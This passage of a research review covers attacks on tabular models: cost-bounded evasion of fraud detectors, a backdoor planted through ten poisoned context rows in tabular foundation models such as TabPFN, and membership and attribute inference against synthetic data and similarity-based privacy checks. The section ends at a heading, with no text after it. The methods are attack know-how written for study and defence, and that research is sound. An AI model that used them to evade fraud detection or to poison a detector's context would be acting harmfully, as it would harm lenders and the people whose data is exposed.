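The experiments used three datasets. TwitterBot holds more than 3,400 accounts, and the attacker in effect gains $1 per follower. IEEE-CIS holds about 600,000 card payments. The attacker can change the device for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the type of card for $20, and gains the amount of the payment. HomeCredit holds about 300,000 loan applicants, and the attacker gains the whole loan. The attacker can change 28 of HomeCredit's 33 columns, at prices from $0.10 for the hour of the application to $10,000 for each deal that raises a credit score.

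Attacks on undefended models were profitable. On IEEE-CIS, the average successful attack earned between about $10 and $125 depending on the model, and attacks on TabNet nearly always succeeded. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 points lower, but that model classified only 62 percent of payments correctly even without an attack. Attacks on XGBoost, a common program for boosted trees, were also profitable. On HomeCredit, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000, mostly because the loans are large. On the Twitter data, an attacker with $1,000 to spend could disguise 80 percent of the accounts, averaged over the three models, but would profit from disguising only 22 percent.

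To judge the defences, Kireev and colleagues trained one model with no protection and another without the columns that an attacker can change. These attacks cannot affect the second model, so a defence is useful only if it produces a more accurate model.

| Dataset | Accuracy with no defence | Accuracy without the changeable columns |
|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| IEEE-CIS | 75.5% | 68.5% |
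| HomeCredit | 68.0% | 55.6% |

For TwitterBot, the best defence is to delete the columns, which loses 0.2 points. On the other two datasets, a defence could do better than deletion.

Both kinds of training worked when the defender's assumptions about the attacker were correct. A cost-bounded attacker made a substantial profit only by spending more than the defender had planned for. On IEEE-CIS, a utility-bounded attacker succeeded only if he was willing to accept a smaller profit than the margin used in training.

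A defender may train a model against the wrong kind of attacker. Against a profit-seeking attacker, training with one budget for every record helped on IEEE-CIS, but a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that deleting the columns was better. On HomeCredit, this training hardly improved on the undefended model, and with a $4,000 budget the attacker's average profit went up. Utility-bounded training improved on the undefended model against both kinds of attacker on both datasets. Even with a margin of $1 million, which protects only the very largest loans, it cut the attack success rate on HomeCredit by 40 percent with no loss of accuracy. Kireev and colleagues conclude that a defender who does not know the attacker's goal should train against profit-seeking attackers.

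The reported profit is an average over successful attacks, so it can rise even when a defence reduces the attacker's total income. If two attacks earn $100 and $1,900 and a defence stops the smaller one, the average rises from $1,000 to $1,900 while the total falls. This may explain part of the increase on HomeCredit, but the defence still failed to improve results there. Against cost-bounded attackers with small budgets, cost-bounded training also gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than utility-bounded training.

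A further test let the attacker's gain vary. He could raise the payment amount at a cost of one dollar for each dollar added, and his gain rose by the same amount, so the increase had no net cost. Utility-bounded training still worked better than no defence, but a stricter margin no longer reliably gave a safer model.

### Robust embeddings for categories

The relaxed cost prices every email domain like the cheapest one. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) instead give each pair of values its own price. A yahoo.com address cost $0.12 in an online shop, while an earthlink.net address required paying for an internet service, which they put at $50. Some old domains take no new users. The earlier method discarded the information that fraudsters rarely use expensive domains, but with separate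 prices a detector can keep treating those domains as a sign of honesty.

Their attack for use in training, Cat-PGD, also requires the fractional categories, such as the shares of Visa and MasterCard, to be non-negative and add up to 1. The earlier method required only that they be non-negative. After each gradient step, the program alternates between enforcing this rule and enforcing the spending limit until both hold. In every setting tested, TabNet models trained this way were more accurate than those trained with the earlier method, both with and without an attack.

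Banks often prefer boosted trees, which have no gradient to follow. Kireev and colleagues address this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each category and are learned in the first layer of a neural network. They train the embeddings against attacks while training the rest of the network normally. A tree could still split between two nearly identical embeddings, so they merge embeddings that lie close together, which prevents the tree from separating those categories. They then train the trees on the merged embeddings with standard software.

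The table gives the percentage of cases that two kinds of tree model classified correctly. The number before the slash is without an attack, and the number after it is under the lab's graph-search attack. The BAF dataset contains a million applications for bank credit, and Credit contains about 20 million simulated card transactions.

| Dataset and attacker's budget | Model | Ordinary training | With robust embeddings |
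|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | Random forest | 83.6 / 48.0 | 81.0 / 81.0 |
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | LightGBM (boosted trees) | 81.2 / 53.9 | 79.3 / 78.5 |
| BAF, $1 | Random forest | 72.3 / 42.8 | 65.8 / 65.8 |
| BAF, $1 | LightGBM | 74.1 / 49.2 | 68.1 / 67.5 |
| Credit, $100 | Random forest | 78.0 / 55.2 | 73.4 / 66.7 |
| Credit, $100 | LightGBM | 83.1 / 69.9 | 79.6 / 72.5 |

On IEEE-CIS, the method greatly improves accuracy under attack with little loss of ordinary accuracy. On Credit, LightGBM lost 3.5 points of ordinary accuracy to gain 2.6 points under attack, which is worthwhile only if attacks are very common. The method again uses a single budget for all records, so it has the earlier problem of assuming an attacker would spend as much on a $200 fraud as on a $2,000 one. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that a small drop in accuracy can cost a business more than the fraud it prevents,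 and suggest using the utility approach to decide whether the trade is worthwhile.

### Columns that depend on one another

Both papers assign a separate cost to changing each column, and the 2023 paper on cost and utility left out columns that depend on one another. This does not work for many tables. In the records of Lending Club, an online lender, the monthly instalment follows from the loan amount, the interest rate and the term. An applicant who changes only the amount produces a record that a simple check would reject. A graph search that changes one column at a time keeps reaching such records unless it also has links that change the amount and the instalment together.

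*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) builds the rules that valid records must follow into the attack. Its gradient method, CAPGD, subtracts a penalty for every broken rule and, after each step, recalculates any column that a formula fixes. It halves its step size when progress stalls. MOEVA, which searches for altered records with a genetic algorithm, is slower but finds attacks that gradient methods miss. The combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first, then MOEVA on the records where CAPGD fails.

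In a comparison on 20 pairings of a dataset with a neural network, the SPRING lab's graph search did better than CAA in only one, by 0.6 points, and CAA was up to 418 times faster. For one network that detects phishing addresses, the graph search lowered accuracy from 93.6 to 93.2 percent, and CAA lowered it to 8.9 percent. CAA is clearly the better test of a model whose input columns have to be consistent with each other. But the comparison limited both attacks by L2 distance and not by price, so it does not show which would work better for a fraudster with $20 to spend.

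Simonetto and colleagues deliberately kept the L2 norm, arguing that imperceptibility still matters where staff review suspicious cases, and that nobody had checked the proposed alternatives, including the lab's, against human judgement or against one another. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used the same distance for a public ranking of more than 200 models on botnets, loans, malware, phishing and survival in intensive care. On phishing, five types of network had nearly equal accuracy, from 92.5 to 94.4 percent, but their accuracy under CAA ranged from 8.9 to 58.0 percent. Adversarial training raised that range to between 56.2 and 91.8 percent, but it left one network unable to recognise bad loans at all.

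Other papers still use imperceptibility as well. *TabAttackBench* (2025) scores attacks on measures that include how many columns they change and by how much. In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) redefine imperceptibility for tables as statistical consistency with real records, and search for attacks within a model of what such records look like.

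In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network trained on Lending Club data in two ways. When they ignored the rules for valid records during the attack and discarded invalid records afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful attacks remained. When the attack instead recalculated the instalment at every step and left the lender's own columns unchanged, it produced 2,832.3. A lender who used only the first method would have thought the model almost safe.

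On IEEE-CIS, the same change produced 4.3 successful attacks, while Kireev and colleagues could make nearly every payment evade TabNet by changing three columns. The models and data preparation differ, but the limit on the attacker probably explains part of the gap. Zeng and colleagues let no entry move by more than 0.1 and then round each category to its largest entry. A Visa code of (1, 0) can become at most (0.9, 0.1), which rounds back to Visa. Their attacker can therefore never switch cards or email domains. The thief in Kireev's paper would have an obvious reason to buy these, and one of them costs twenty cents. Zeng and colleagues describe their limit as a stress test and leave budgets based on money and profit to future work.

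### Models that read their examples at the time of use

Since 2025, researchers have also attacked tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL. These models train once on a huge number of artificial tables. To classify a new payment, they read it alongside a few thousand labelled payments, called the context, and need no training on the bank's own data.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, ran CAA against TabPFN and TabICL. On Lending Club data, accuracy on the class under attack fell from about 60 percent to 9.0 for TabPFN and 10.2 for TabICL. XGBoost scored 10.3 under attack, and the most robust specialised network scored 52.6. Replacing rows of the context with attacked versions raised a foundation model's accuracy under attack from 9.9 to 41.2 percent without retraining, but a specialised network with adversarial training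 reached 81.5. Attackers can also use a foundation model as a stand-in for a bank's detector without training anything.

Resistance to deliberate evasion differs from resistance to messy data. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that TabPFN was on average 2.6 points more accurate than XGBoost on 49 clean datasets and kept a lead under all eight distortions of the data, though one lead was within the margin of error.

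Attackers can also target a tabular foundation model through its context. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) planted 10 altered rows in a context of 2,000 network traffic records. Each row carried a fixed pattern in a few columns and the false label "benign". TabPFN-2.5 then classified 96 percent of malicious records with the pattern as benign, and TabICL 99.7 percent, while accuracy on normal traffic barely changed. XGBoost, trained on clean data, classified none of them as benign. The attacker had to be able to write false labels, and a routine check might catch the pattern's extreme values. Unlike an attacker facing the fraud detector, however, this one pays once to plant the rows and can then reuse the pattern indefinitely, so a limit on spending per payment underestimates what he can afford.

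### Whether a defender can know the prices

The most common criticism of the cost approach is that a bank has to guess what its attackers pay. Kireev and colleagues reply that a lower bound on those costs is enough. If the detector withstands a thief who can get a new card for $20, it also withstands one who must pay $30.

The argument is sound, but underestimating the attacker's costs reduces the model's accuracy. At the extreme, a defender who assumes that every change is free must ignore every column the attacker can change, which lowers accuracy by 7 points on IEEE-CIS and by more than 12 on HomeCredit. The lower bound is therefore useful only if it is well above zero. The defender must also guess an upper bound on what the attacker gains or is willing to spend. Kireev and colleagues name this dependence on correct estimates as the main limitation of their work. The cost per payment also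 falls with scale, since a thief can use one device emulator for a thousand payments.

The risk of detection is easier to include. If a human reviewer has a 30 percent chance of stopping a $2,000 fraud, the expected gain is $1,400, and the defender can use that figure instead of $2,000. This partly addresses the concern about staff who review suspicious cases, if someone can estimate the chance of detection.

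Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *CaFA*, that analysts have to set dollar prices by hand for each new subject. Their system instead derives a cost from the data by combining the number of columns changed with the size of the largest change relative to the column's normal spread. It also finds the rules that link columns automatically, by looking for combinations of values that almost never occur. This saves a lot of work and suits an engineer who wants a first test of many models. But an analyst cannot compute from the table that a gmail.com address is nearly free or that some other domain is closed to new customers.

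Even when the cost of altering a record is estimated correctly, an attack works only if someone can make the change in practice. Kireev and colleagues allow only feasible records, so whoever applies their method must first specify which records are feasible. Nassiri and colleagues let every column change in their evasion tests, and say their results don't establish that an attacker could generate such traffic. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to turn altered records back into working phishing pages. Records that obeyed their automatically discovered rules became working pages more often than records from earlier methods.

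## Testing whether synthetic data protects the people in it

An attacker who gets a file of synthetic records can try to learn about the real people behind them. In *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022) measured how often such attacks succeed and compared the result with an older method of anonymisation.

The usual argument for synthetic data is that none of its rows describes a real person, so there should be no one's record to find. A hospital, for example, fits a generative model to its patients' records. The model learns the patterns in the table and produces new rows with similar patterns, and the hospital publishes only those. Older methods keep the real rows and blur or delete parts of them, so each remaining row still describes one person, and someone who knows enough about her can find it.

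Giomi, Boenisch and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data*, found synthetic data least vulnerable to attacks that rely on one-to-one links between real and artificial records. But a synthetic file can reveal that someone was a patient even if no row matches them, because the generator learned from the real records, and a sufficiently unusual record may change the whole output.

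### One expensive patient

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients whose bills run up to $200,000 and average $30,000. Ana's treatment cost $2.4 million, and the attacker wants to know whether she was also a patient there. The hospital uses a simple generator that divides the range from zero to the largest bill into 20 equal buckets and counts the patients in each. It then draws 1,000 artificial bills in the same proportions, placing each at a random point in its bucket.

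If Ana was not a patient, the buckets are $10,000 wide and the artificial bills average about $30,000. If she was, the largest bill is $2.4 million and the buckets are $120,000 wide. If 970 of the other patients then fall in the lowest bucket and 30 in the next, the generator spreads the 970 evenly between zero and $120,000. Their average rises to $60,000, and the average of the whole file comes to about $66,000. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one artificial patient lands in Ana's bucket, but even if none does, the attacker can tell from the average that somebody with a very large bill was in the data.

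Ben's bill was $25,000. His presence changes one count by one, and the attacker learns practically nothing about him.

### The linkability game

Stadler and colleagues formalize this as a game between the data holder and the attacker, which they use to measure a form of membership inference they call linkability.

1. The attacker names a target and knows her complete record.
2. The data holder draws 1,000 records at random and tosses a secret coin. On heads, he adds the target's record.
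3. He trains a generator on the result and draws a synthetic dataset from it.
4. He tosses a second coin in the open and hands over either the real dataset or the synthetic one.
5. The attacker guesses whether the target's record was in the data.

The attacker has a reference set of 10,000 records from the same population and can train the same type of generator. *Synthetic Data: Revisiting the Privacy-Utility Trade-off* (Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024), a later critical analysis of the experiment, describes a typical preparation. The attacker draws ten datasets of 1,000 records and trains a generator on each, then does the same with the target's record added. He produces ten synthetic datasets from each generator, which gives him 100 from generators trained without the target's record and 100 from generators trained with it.

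He then reduces each synthetic dataset to a short list of numbers, called features. One version of the attack uses simple statistics, such as the mean, median and variance of each numeric column and the most and least common values of each categorical column. Another uses a histogram of every column, and a third uses the correlations between pairs of columns. He trains a classifier on the 200 labelled lists to tell "target in" from "target out". The classifier works for only one target, so he has to repeat the whole process for the next person.

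The score is the attacker's advantage. Stadler and colleagues are interested in how much a person gains when the hospital publishes synthetic data in place of the real records, so they define

privacy gain = advantage with the real data − advantage with the synthetic data.

With the real data, the attacker can look for the target's row, so his advantage is 1. The privacy gain is therefore 1 minus his advantage with the synthetic data. If his classifier flags Ana as present in 95 of 100 rounds with her data and 5 of 100 without it, his advantage is 0.90 and her gain is only 0.10. For Ben, the counts might be 52 and 48, which gives an advantage of 0.04 and a gain of 0.96.

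### Guessing a missing attribute

The second game tests attribute inference. On the hospital data, the secrets were the patient's race and length of stay. The script, *inference_cli.py*, draws a dataset without any of the targets, trains the generator on it and produces synthetic rows. It then fits a model to those rows to predict the secret column from the others, using linear regression for numbers and a random forest for categories. It applies this model to what the attacker knows about a target to guess the secret, then adds the target's record to the data, retrains the generator and guesses again.

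The attacker's advantage is his rate of correct guesses with the target in the data minus his rate without her. Suppose he guesses Ana's 41-day stay correctly 5 percent of the time when her record is absent and 15 percent when it is present. His advantage is 0.10. From the real data he could read the answer off her row, for an advantage of 0.95, so her gain from synthetic data is the difference, 0.85. If he is right about Ben's race 90 percent of the time without Ben's record, even the real data gives him an advantage of only 0.10, so Ben's gain cannot be larger than that.

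*A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (2023) uses another method to separate leaks from guesses that would have succeeded anyway. It replaces the target's secret with a random value before the generator is trained. Patterns in the population then cannot help the attacker, so any success beyond chance comes from the target's record.

### Data, generators and the older method

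Stadler and colleagues tested five generators on two tables, training the two differentially private ones with epsilon at 0.1, 1 and 10. The Texas table holds hospital discharge records with 18 columns, 11 categorical and 7 numerical. The Adult table holds census records with 15 columns.

| Generator | How it makes records | Differentially private |
|---|---|---|
| Independent histograms | Draws each column separately | No |
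| BayNet | Learns a network of which columns depend on which | No |
| CTGAN | Trains one neural network to make records and another to spot fakes | No |
| PrivBayes | Works like BayNet, with noise added to the learning | Yes |
| PATE-GAN | Trains a neural generator on noisy votes from models that each saw a separate part of the data | Yes |

The script picks targets at random and lets the researcher add others by hand. The main Texas comparison covers five outliers, patients with extreme values for total, accommodation and ancillary charges.

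For the older method, Stadler and colleagues adapted a procedure from the health service NHS England. It caps every number at the column's 95th percentile, deletes records with rare categories, and then enforces k-anonymity, which requires at least k people to share each combination of identifying details. They chose k = 10 and treated state, sex, race, ethnicity and age as the identifying details, so the procedure removed any patient who shared her combination with fewer than nine others.

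They don't say how many rounds of the games they played. The *Artifact Appendix*, which documents the published code, says its example runs use fewer rounds than the paper, so their results vary more. The example runs still take about three hours on a laptop because each round requires training new generators.

### What the attacks found

Generators without differential privacy left some of the outliers exposed, but they protected most of them better than the older method did. Most of the five Texas outliers had a larger privacy gain under BayNet than under the NHS procedure, and a larger gain still under PrivBayes with epsilon at 1. Attribute inference tests gave similar results, and Sarmin and colleagues cite this as their reason for not repeating those tests. Stadler writes in a summary of the paper that the older method left some outliers with a gain far below 1.

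Stadler and colleagues conclude that synthetic data offers no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than traditional anonymisation. Synthetic data does protect people, they conclude, but it becomes less useful for analysis as the protection increases.

They measured utility on the Texas data in three ways. They trained a classifier on the released records to predict a patient's risk of dying, then tested it on real patients. They compared the average and median charges and the frequency of each risk category with the real figures. They also checked how much one outlier's presence in the training data changed the predictions for other outliers. According to Stadler's summary, the classifier performed substantially worse when trained on differentially private records than on raw or sanitised ones.

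The outlier test helps show why. A researcher who studies very expensive cases needs the synthetic data to reflect them. If it does, the data depends on a handful of people, and an attacker can exploit that dependence. A generator that ignores outliers protects them well but is no use to this researcher.

### Guarantees that the software did not keep

PrivBayes and PATE-GAN are differentially private on paper, which caps correct alarms at e^ε times the false ones, and correct all-clears likewise. With δ = 0, the advantage can therefore be at most

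(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1),

which is about 0.05 for epsilon at 0.1 and 0.46 for epsilon at 1. The privacy gain in the linkability game must be at least 0.95 or 0.54. For two of the five outliers, the gain was below 0.1.

Stadler and colleagues traced much of the problem to a step before the private training. The programs read the smallest and largest value of each numeric column, and the list of categories, directly from the real records. Noise added later cannot hide these values and categories. The bucket generator leaks Ana's presence the same way, since her bill sets the width of the buckets. When the researchers fixed the ranges and categories in advance, the gain improved considerably but still fell short of the guarantee. They suspected other faults in the software but did not find them.

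In the example, the hospital could announce beforehand that bills run from zero to $5 million, so the buckets are $250,000 wide whether or not Ana is in the data. All the ordinary patients fall in the lowest bucket, and the artificial bills average about $125,000, compared with a real average of $30,000. The attacker can still look for an artificial patient in Ana's bucket, which he finds 63 percent of the time if she was in the data and never if she was not. To hide her, the hospital has to add noise of about one patient to every bucket's count. At epsilon = 1, with negative counts treated as zero, the noise creates nine or ten artificial patients with bills of up to $5 million and raises the average to almost $150,000. Better generators distort the data less, but Stadler's summary reports the same pattern for the tested programs, whose utility dropped substantially once they met all the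 assumptions of the guarantee.

Later work has confirmed the leak and narrowed what the original attack can prove. Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy*, ran the lab's attack on a table of 4,898 wines. The wine they targeted had values of 289 and 440 in two columns where no other wine exceeded 146.5 and 366.5. They trained 200 generators with it and 200 without it, using PrivBayes and another private generator called MST. When the program took each column's range from the data, the attack was almost perfect. When they supplied the ranges, or estimated them with a differentially private procedure, the attack did no better than guessing in all but one configuration. This remained true with epsilon at 100, which is a very weak privacy guarantee. For a second target, which was far from the other wines but within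 their ranges, the attack was close to guessing at every setting.

Ganev and colleagues suggest that the attack may mostly detect badly chosen ranges and reveal little about the generators themselves. That is a fair reading for these two generators, one small table and the simple-summary version of the attack, and it makes the case against careful implementations weaker than the 2022 paper implies. It doesn't protect a hospital that uses standard software, since popular libraries commonly take ranges from the data. Estimating the ranges privately fixes this with a modest loss of utility, which *The Importance of Being Discrete* (2025), a companion study, puts at 2.5 to 8 percent on average.

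Sarmin and colleagues reject the finding altogether. They argue that the bound on the attacker's advantage assumes that datasets with and without the target come from the same distribution, and that forcing an outlier into one of them breaks this assumption. One well-known proof of such a bound does assume this. But differential privacy covers any two datasets that differ in one record, however unusual the record, so the bound still holds after averaging over random draws of the other 1,000 records. An attacker who exceeds the bound in this game has shown that the program as a whole does not provide the promised privacy guarantee. The ranges are a much better explanation for the finding.

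### Was the comparison fair?

Sarmin and colleagues have stronger objections to the comparison with k-anonymity. The 1,000-record samples almost never contained another outlier, so the attacker's classifier only had to detect unusually high charges. In reality, some other patient might have had a bill as large as Ana's. When Sarmin and colleagues added a different outlier to the datasets that lacked the target, the classifier often confused the two, and the measured privacy gain rose sharply.

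This matters to anyone who wants to use the results to estimate the probability that a real person is exposed. It is a weaker criticism of the attack, because Sarmin and colleagues did not retrain the classifier for the new situation. An attacker who expected the data to contain other expensive patients would train the classifier on data that includes them and look for what sets Ana apart. If he knows that nobody else in the region had a bill like hers, the original game describes his position well.

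Sarmin and colleagues also point out that Stadler and colleagues capped extreme values for the NHS procedure but not for the generators. The generators were therefore trained on extreme bills, which made them worse at protecting privacy and preserving averages. This criticism is right, because a hospital can cap its data before it trains a generator, and the NHS guidance recommends capping. Sarmin and colleagues repeated the comparison with capping for every method and with several values of k. The table gives part of their results on the Texas data. The last column counts how many of the five outliers the lab's attack could detect when other outliers were present and at least 60 percent of its alarms had to be correct.

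| Release | Classifier's accuracy | Attacker's advantage | Outliers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS procedure, k = 5 | 68% | 0.81 | 4 |
| NHS procedure, k = 10 | 65% | 0.78 | 3 |
| NHS procedure, k = 20 | 64% | 0.73 | 2 |
| BayNet, 5 bins | 72% | 0.67 | 0 |
| PrivBayes, epsilon 0.1 | 23% | 0.75 | 0 |
| PrivBayes, epsilon 10 | 65% | 0.81 | 0 |
| PATE-GAN, epsilon 0.1 | 51% | 0.52 | 0 |
| PATE-GAN, epsilon 10 | 63% | 0.67 | 0 |

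BayNet beats the NHS procedure on every measure, and Sarmin and colleagues found at least one generator with a better trade-off on each of the three tables they tried. These results contradict the 2022 conclusion as a general claim. But BayNet offers no formal privacy guarantee. On this task, neither differentially private generator was clearly more useful than k = 10, even with epsilon at 10. PrivBayes at 0.1 did far worse than always predicting the most common category, which scores about 64 percent. The re-run therefore supports the lab's finding that strict differential privacy greatly reduced the usefulness of data from generators of this kind.

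The column for the attacker's advantage deserves little weight. It comes from a different attack, which targets a classifier trained on the released data. For k-anonymity, the "members" are the sanitised rows the classifier was trained on, while for synthetic data they are real rows that were not in its training data, so the attack is easier against k-anonymity. The PrivBayes figure is also suspicious. A program that met its privacy guarantee at epsilon = 0.1 would limit a membership attacker's advantage to about 0.05, but the figure in the table is 0.75. Either the software leaks or the attack is detecting something besides membership.

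### Why nobody can say in advance who is protected

Stadler and colleagues also conclude that the trade-off is unpredictable with synthetic data. With the NHS procedure, the hospital knows what it has removed. An analyst can see that no bill exceeds the 95th percentile, and so knows that the release is useless for studying the most expensive cases. The hospital can also check whether a patient's row was removed. If it wasn't, someone who knows enough of her other details may find it.

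A generator gives the hospital no such list. BayNet chooses which columns to connect based on the data, and CTGAN's neural networks learn whatever patterns help them produce convincing records. The hospital sets some parameters, but it cannot tell from them which correlations will survive or whose record will leave a trace, and both can change when it retrains the model. To find out, it would have to play the game for every patient, with a new set of generators each time. Testing a few patients would not be enough, because risk varies so much between records.

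The re-run by Sarmin and colleagues gives this argument some unintended support. With epsilon fixed at 5, PATE-GAN gave an attacker an advantage of 0.67 on the Texas data, 0.55 on the Adult data and 0.04 on a table of credit card customers. But k-anonymity was erratic too. On the Adult and credit card data, k = 5 gave better measured privacy than k = 10 or more, even though a higher k deletes more records. So a hospital can predict how k-anonymity will change its table and still misjudge how well an attacker will do.

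Part of the criticism does not apply to two kinds of generator. Independent histograms preserve only the distribution of each column, so an analyst knows which few analyses the release can support. MST measures each column and some pairs of columns, then generates records that agree with these measurements. A data holder could publish the list of pairs. If implemented correctly, differential privacy also makes the worst-case privacy loss predictable, because the same limit applies to every patient. Utility is still hard to predict, because the noise distorts results for small groups the most and the hospital may not know which of these groups future researchers will study.

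### How much the attacker needs to know

The attacker in these games has the target's full record, thousands of similar records and the training program. A curious neighbour would have none of this, but an insurer might have most of it. Reference data can be easy to get, since the Texas health department publishes its discharge records as a public use file. A gain of 0.1 for Ana means that a well-prepared attacker would usually detect her, but it doesn't measure how often anyone will try.

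Membership also isn't always as revealing as it was for the borrowers who had missed repayments. If the hospital published synthetic data about all the residents of Texas, an attacker who learned that Ana was included would learn only that she lives there. The game is still useful as a warning in such cases, because an output that changes visibly with one record may reveal other things about that person. But attribute inference is the better measure of harm.

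The games also average over many random datasets, while the hospital has only one. *Lost in the Averages* (2024) describes this averaging as the usual way to evaluate such attacks. Ana's gain of 0.1 is an average over datasets the hospital might have had. Her actual risk is lower than this average if the hospital treated three other patients with bills above $2 million, and may be higher if its other patients were unusually cheap to treat.

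Dataset size probably matters too, because one patient among 1,000 has more influence on a mean than one among a million. But a single bill of $2.4 million stretches the range of the buckets just as far among a million ordinary patients, and only another bill of that size, or a range fixed in advance, would hide it.

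## Later attacks, private generators and the legal test for anonymity

The 2022 attack game needs hundreds of new generators for every person tested, so companies that sell synthetic data usually rely on a quicker check of how close the artificial records come to the real ones. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) examined the public claims of twelve such companies. All twelve used a similarity-based check or filter, and five offered no differentially private training.

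### Distance to the closest record

The data holder sets some real records aside and trains the generator on the rest. For each artificial record x, a program then finds the most similar record in the training data D:

DCR(x, D) = min d(x, x′) over all x′ in D.

DCR stands for "distance to closest record". The distance d is usually the straight-line distance for numbers, plus a fixed amount for every category that differs. The program measures d from each artificial record to its closest training record, then does the same for the real records it set aside, to show how close people outside the training data naturally come to it. It then compares the 5th percentile of the two lists. If that is 3 for the artificial records and 2 for the set-aside records, the file passes. Companies often add a count of exact copies, and a ratio between the distances to the nearest and second-nearest record.

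The check catches a generator that mostly copies its training data, and it takes little compute. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025), a review, calls it "quantitative and easily interpretable". But it can miss an obvious exposure, as Yao, Krčo and colleagues found with the Adult census table in *The DCR Delusion* (2025). Only one of the table's 48,842 records gives the native country as "Holland-Netherlands". The country appeared in 92 percent of the synthetic files from the neural generator CTGAN when that record was in the training data, and in none when it was not. Anyone who sees the country in a synthetic file therefore knows that this person was in the training data. In the terms of the 2022 experiments, the attacker's advantage is 0.92 and the person's privacy gain is 0.08.

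All of these files passed. Suppose an artificial record shares the person's country but differs from them in eight other columns and from another real person in only three. The program records a distance of 3, which looks harmless. Country is one of 15 columns, and the distance gives it no more weight than the others.

Yao and colleagues tested three generators on three tables, and in seven of the nine pairings every synthetic file passed all three checks. They ran a membership attack on 100 unusual records in each pairing and measured its AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a file made with the person's record above one made without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. The attack scored above 0.6 on many records and above 0.8 on some. In the pairing with the most failures, 12 percent of files failed, and the attack did equally well with or without those files.

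They also attacked all 1,000 records in one dataset, with BayNet as the generator. The AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 people and at least 0.6 for 200. This suggests that more people are at risk than the 2022 finding did, when randomly chosen records had seemed almost perfectly safe. An attack with an AUC of 0.6 is still weak against any one person, so the 54 are the greater worry.

Ganev and De Cristofaro show that the checks can fail even in principle. A synthetic file that reproduces all the held-out records passes because its distances are identical to theirs, even though it publishes half of the real data. A file that contains every outlier, very slightly altered, plus thousands of copies of one ordinary point also passes, because the copies determine the 5th percentile of the distances and hide the outliers.

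The checks themselves can also leak information. Many vendors let customers generate files, edit them and see the privacy scores, so a customer can score a file with and without Ana's record. If the number of exact matches rises, her record was in the training data. This attack took two queries and under a second, and it was right every time against five generators. On the same target, the SPRING lab's 2022 attack had an AUC of 0.51 to 0.95 and took 2 to 121 hours.

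A longer version of the attack changes promising records one column at a time until the reported distance falls to zero. It recovered between 78 and 100 percent of the outliers in full. Differentially private training did not help, because the scores were still computed from the unprotected records. The attack needs access to the vendor's platform. With one file and one set of scores, it recovered 8 to 17 percent of outliers on the smallest census table, and most of its guesses were wrong. It recovered nobody on the larger tables. Of the two companies the researchers warned, one withdrew its similarity filters and the other added differentially private training.

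### Attacks that need less

The 2022 attack required thousands of records similar to the real ones. In *Synthetic is all you need*, Guépin, Meeus and colleagues (2023) removed that requirement by developing attacks that use only synthetic data. They considered an attacker who can query the generator and another who has only the released file, and membership attacks still succeeded on two real datasets and two generators.

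The attack in *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* needs no knowledge of the generator either. It exploits the accuracy that makes synthetic data useful. Suppose the attacker knows everything about three patients except whether they have diabetes. Ana and Ben are the only married patients in their town, and Ben and Carla are the only patients over 80. In the synthetic file, half of the married people from that town have diabetes, and everyone over 80 has it. If those shares match the real ones, Ben and Carla have diabetes and Ana does not.

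Real shares are only approximately right, so the attacker collects thousands of them and looks for the answers that fit best. He gives each person i an unknown value tᵢ between 0 and 1, and a standard solver minimises

Σⱼ |rⱼ − Qⱼ(t)|,

where rⱼ is the count suggested by the synthetic file for group j and Qⱼ(t) is the count implied by the unknowns. He then rounds each tᵢ. Because he knows the other columns, he can take only the share from the synthetic file and apply it to the true size of the group, which raised accuracy by up to 11.2 points. The largest attack took under 20 minutes.

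The tests used samples of 1,000 records from a census survey and from fire-department calls. A coin toss set each target's secret, so guessing scores 50 percent. RAP, which adjusts its records until their statistics match those of the real data, was the most exposed generator.

| Synthetic records released by RAP | Attack accuracy, census | Attack accuracy, fire calls |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.4% | 54.8% |
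| 1,000 | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 87.4% | 94.8% |

A larger release has less random error, which helps both the researcher and the attacker. Testing a small sample therefore doesn't measure the privacy risk of a product that offers unlimited records. No generator without differential privacy kept the attack below 60 percent accuracy while keeping the average error of common statistics below 20 percent. The attack did no better than guessing against CTGAN, but the average error of CTGAN's statistics never fell below 20 percent.

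The attacker here has to know every other column for all 1,000 people. That is a lot to know, but a statistics office sometimes publishes both a de-identified table and a synthetic one from the same source, as the US Census Bureau has done with its survey of income.

Data holders also needed a way to find the people most at risk without testing an attack on every record. *Achilles' Heels* (Meeus, Guépin and colleagues, 2023) ranks records by the distance to their closest neighbours in the real data and tests the most isolated. This finds vulnerable records better than random selection, but when Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 records, many of the vulnerable ones were not among the 100 the ranking chose. A hospital can therefore use the ranking to find patients at risk, but not to show that the others are safe.

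### Diffusion and language models

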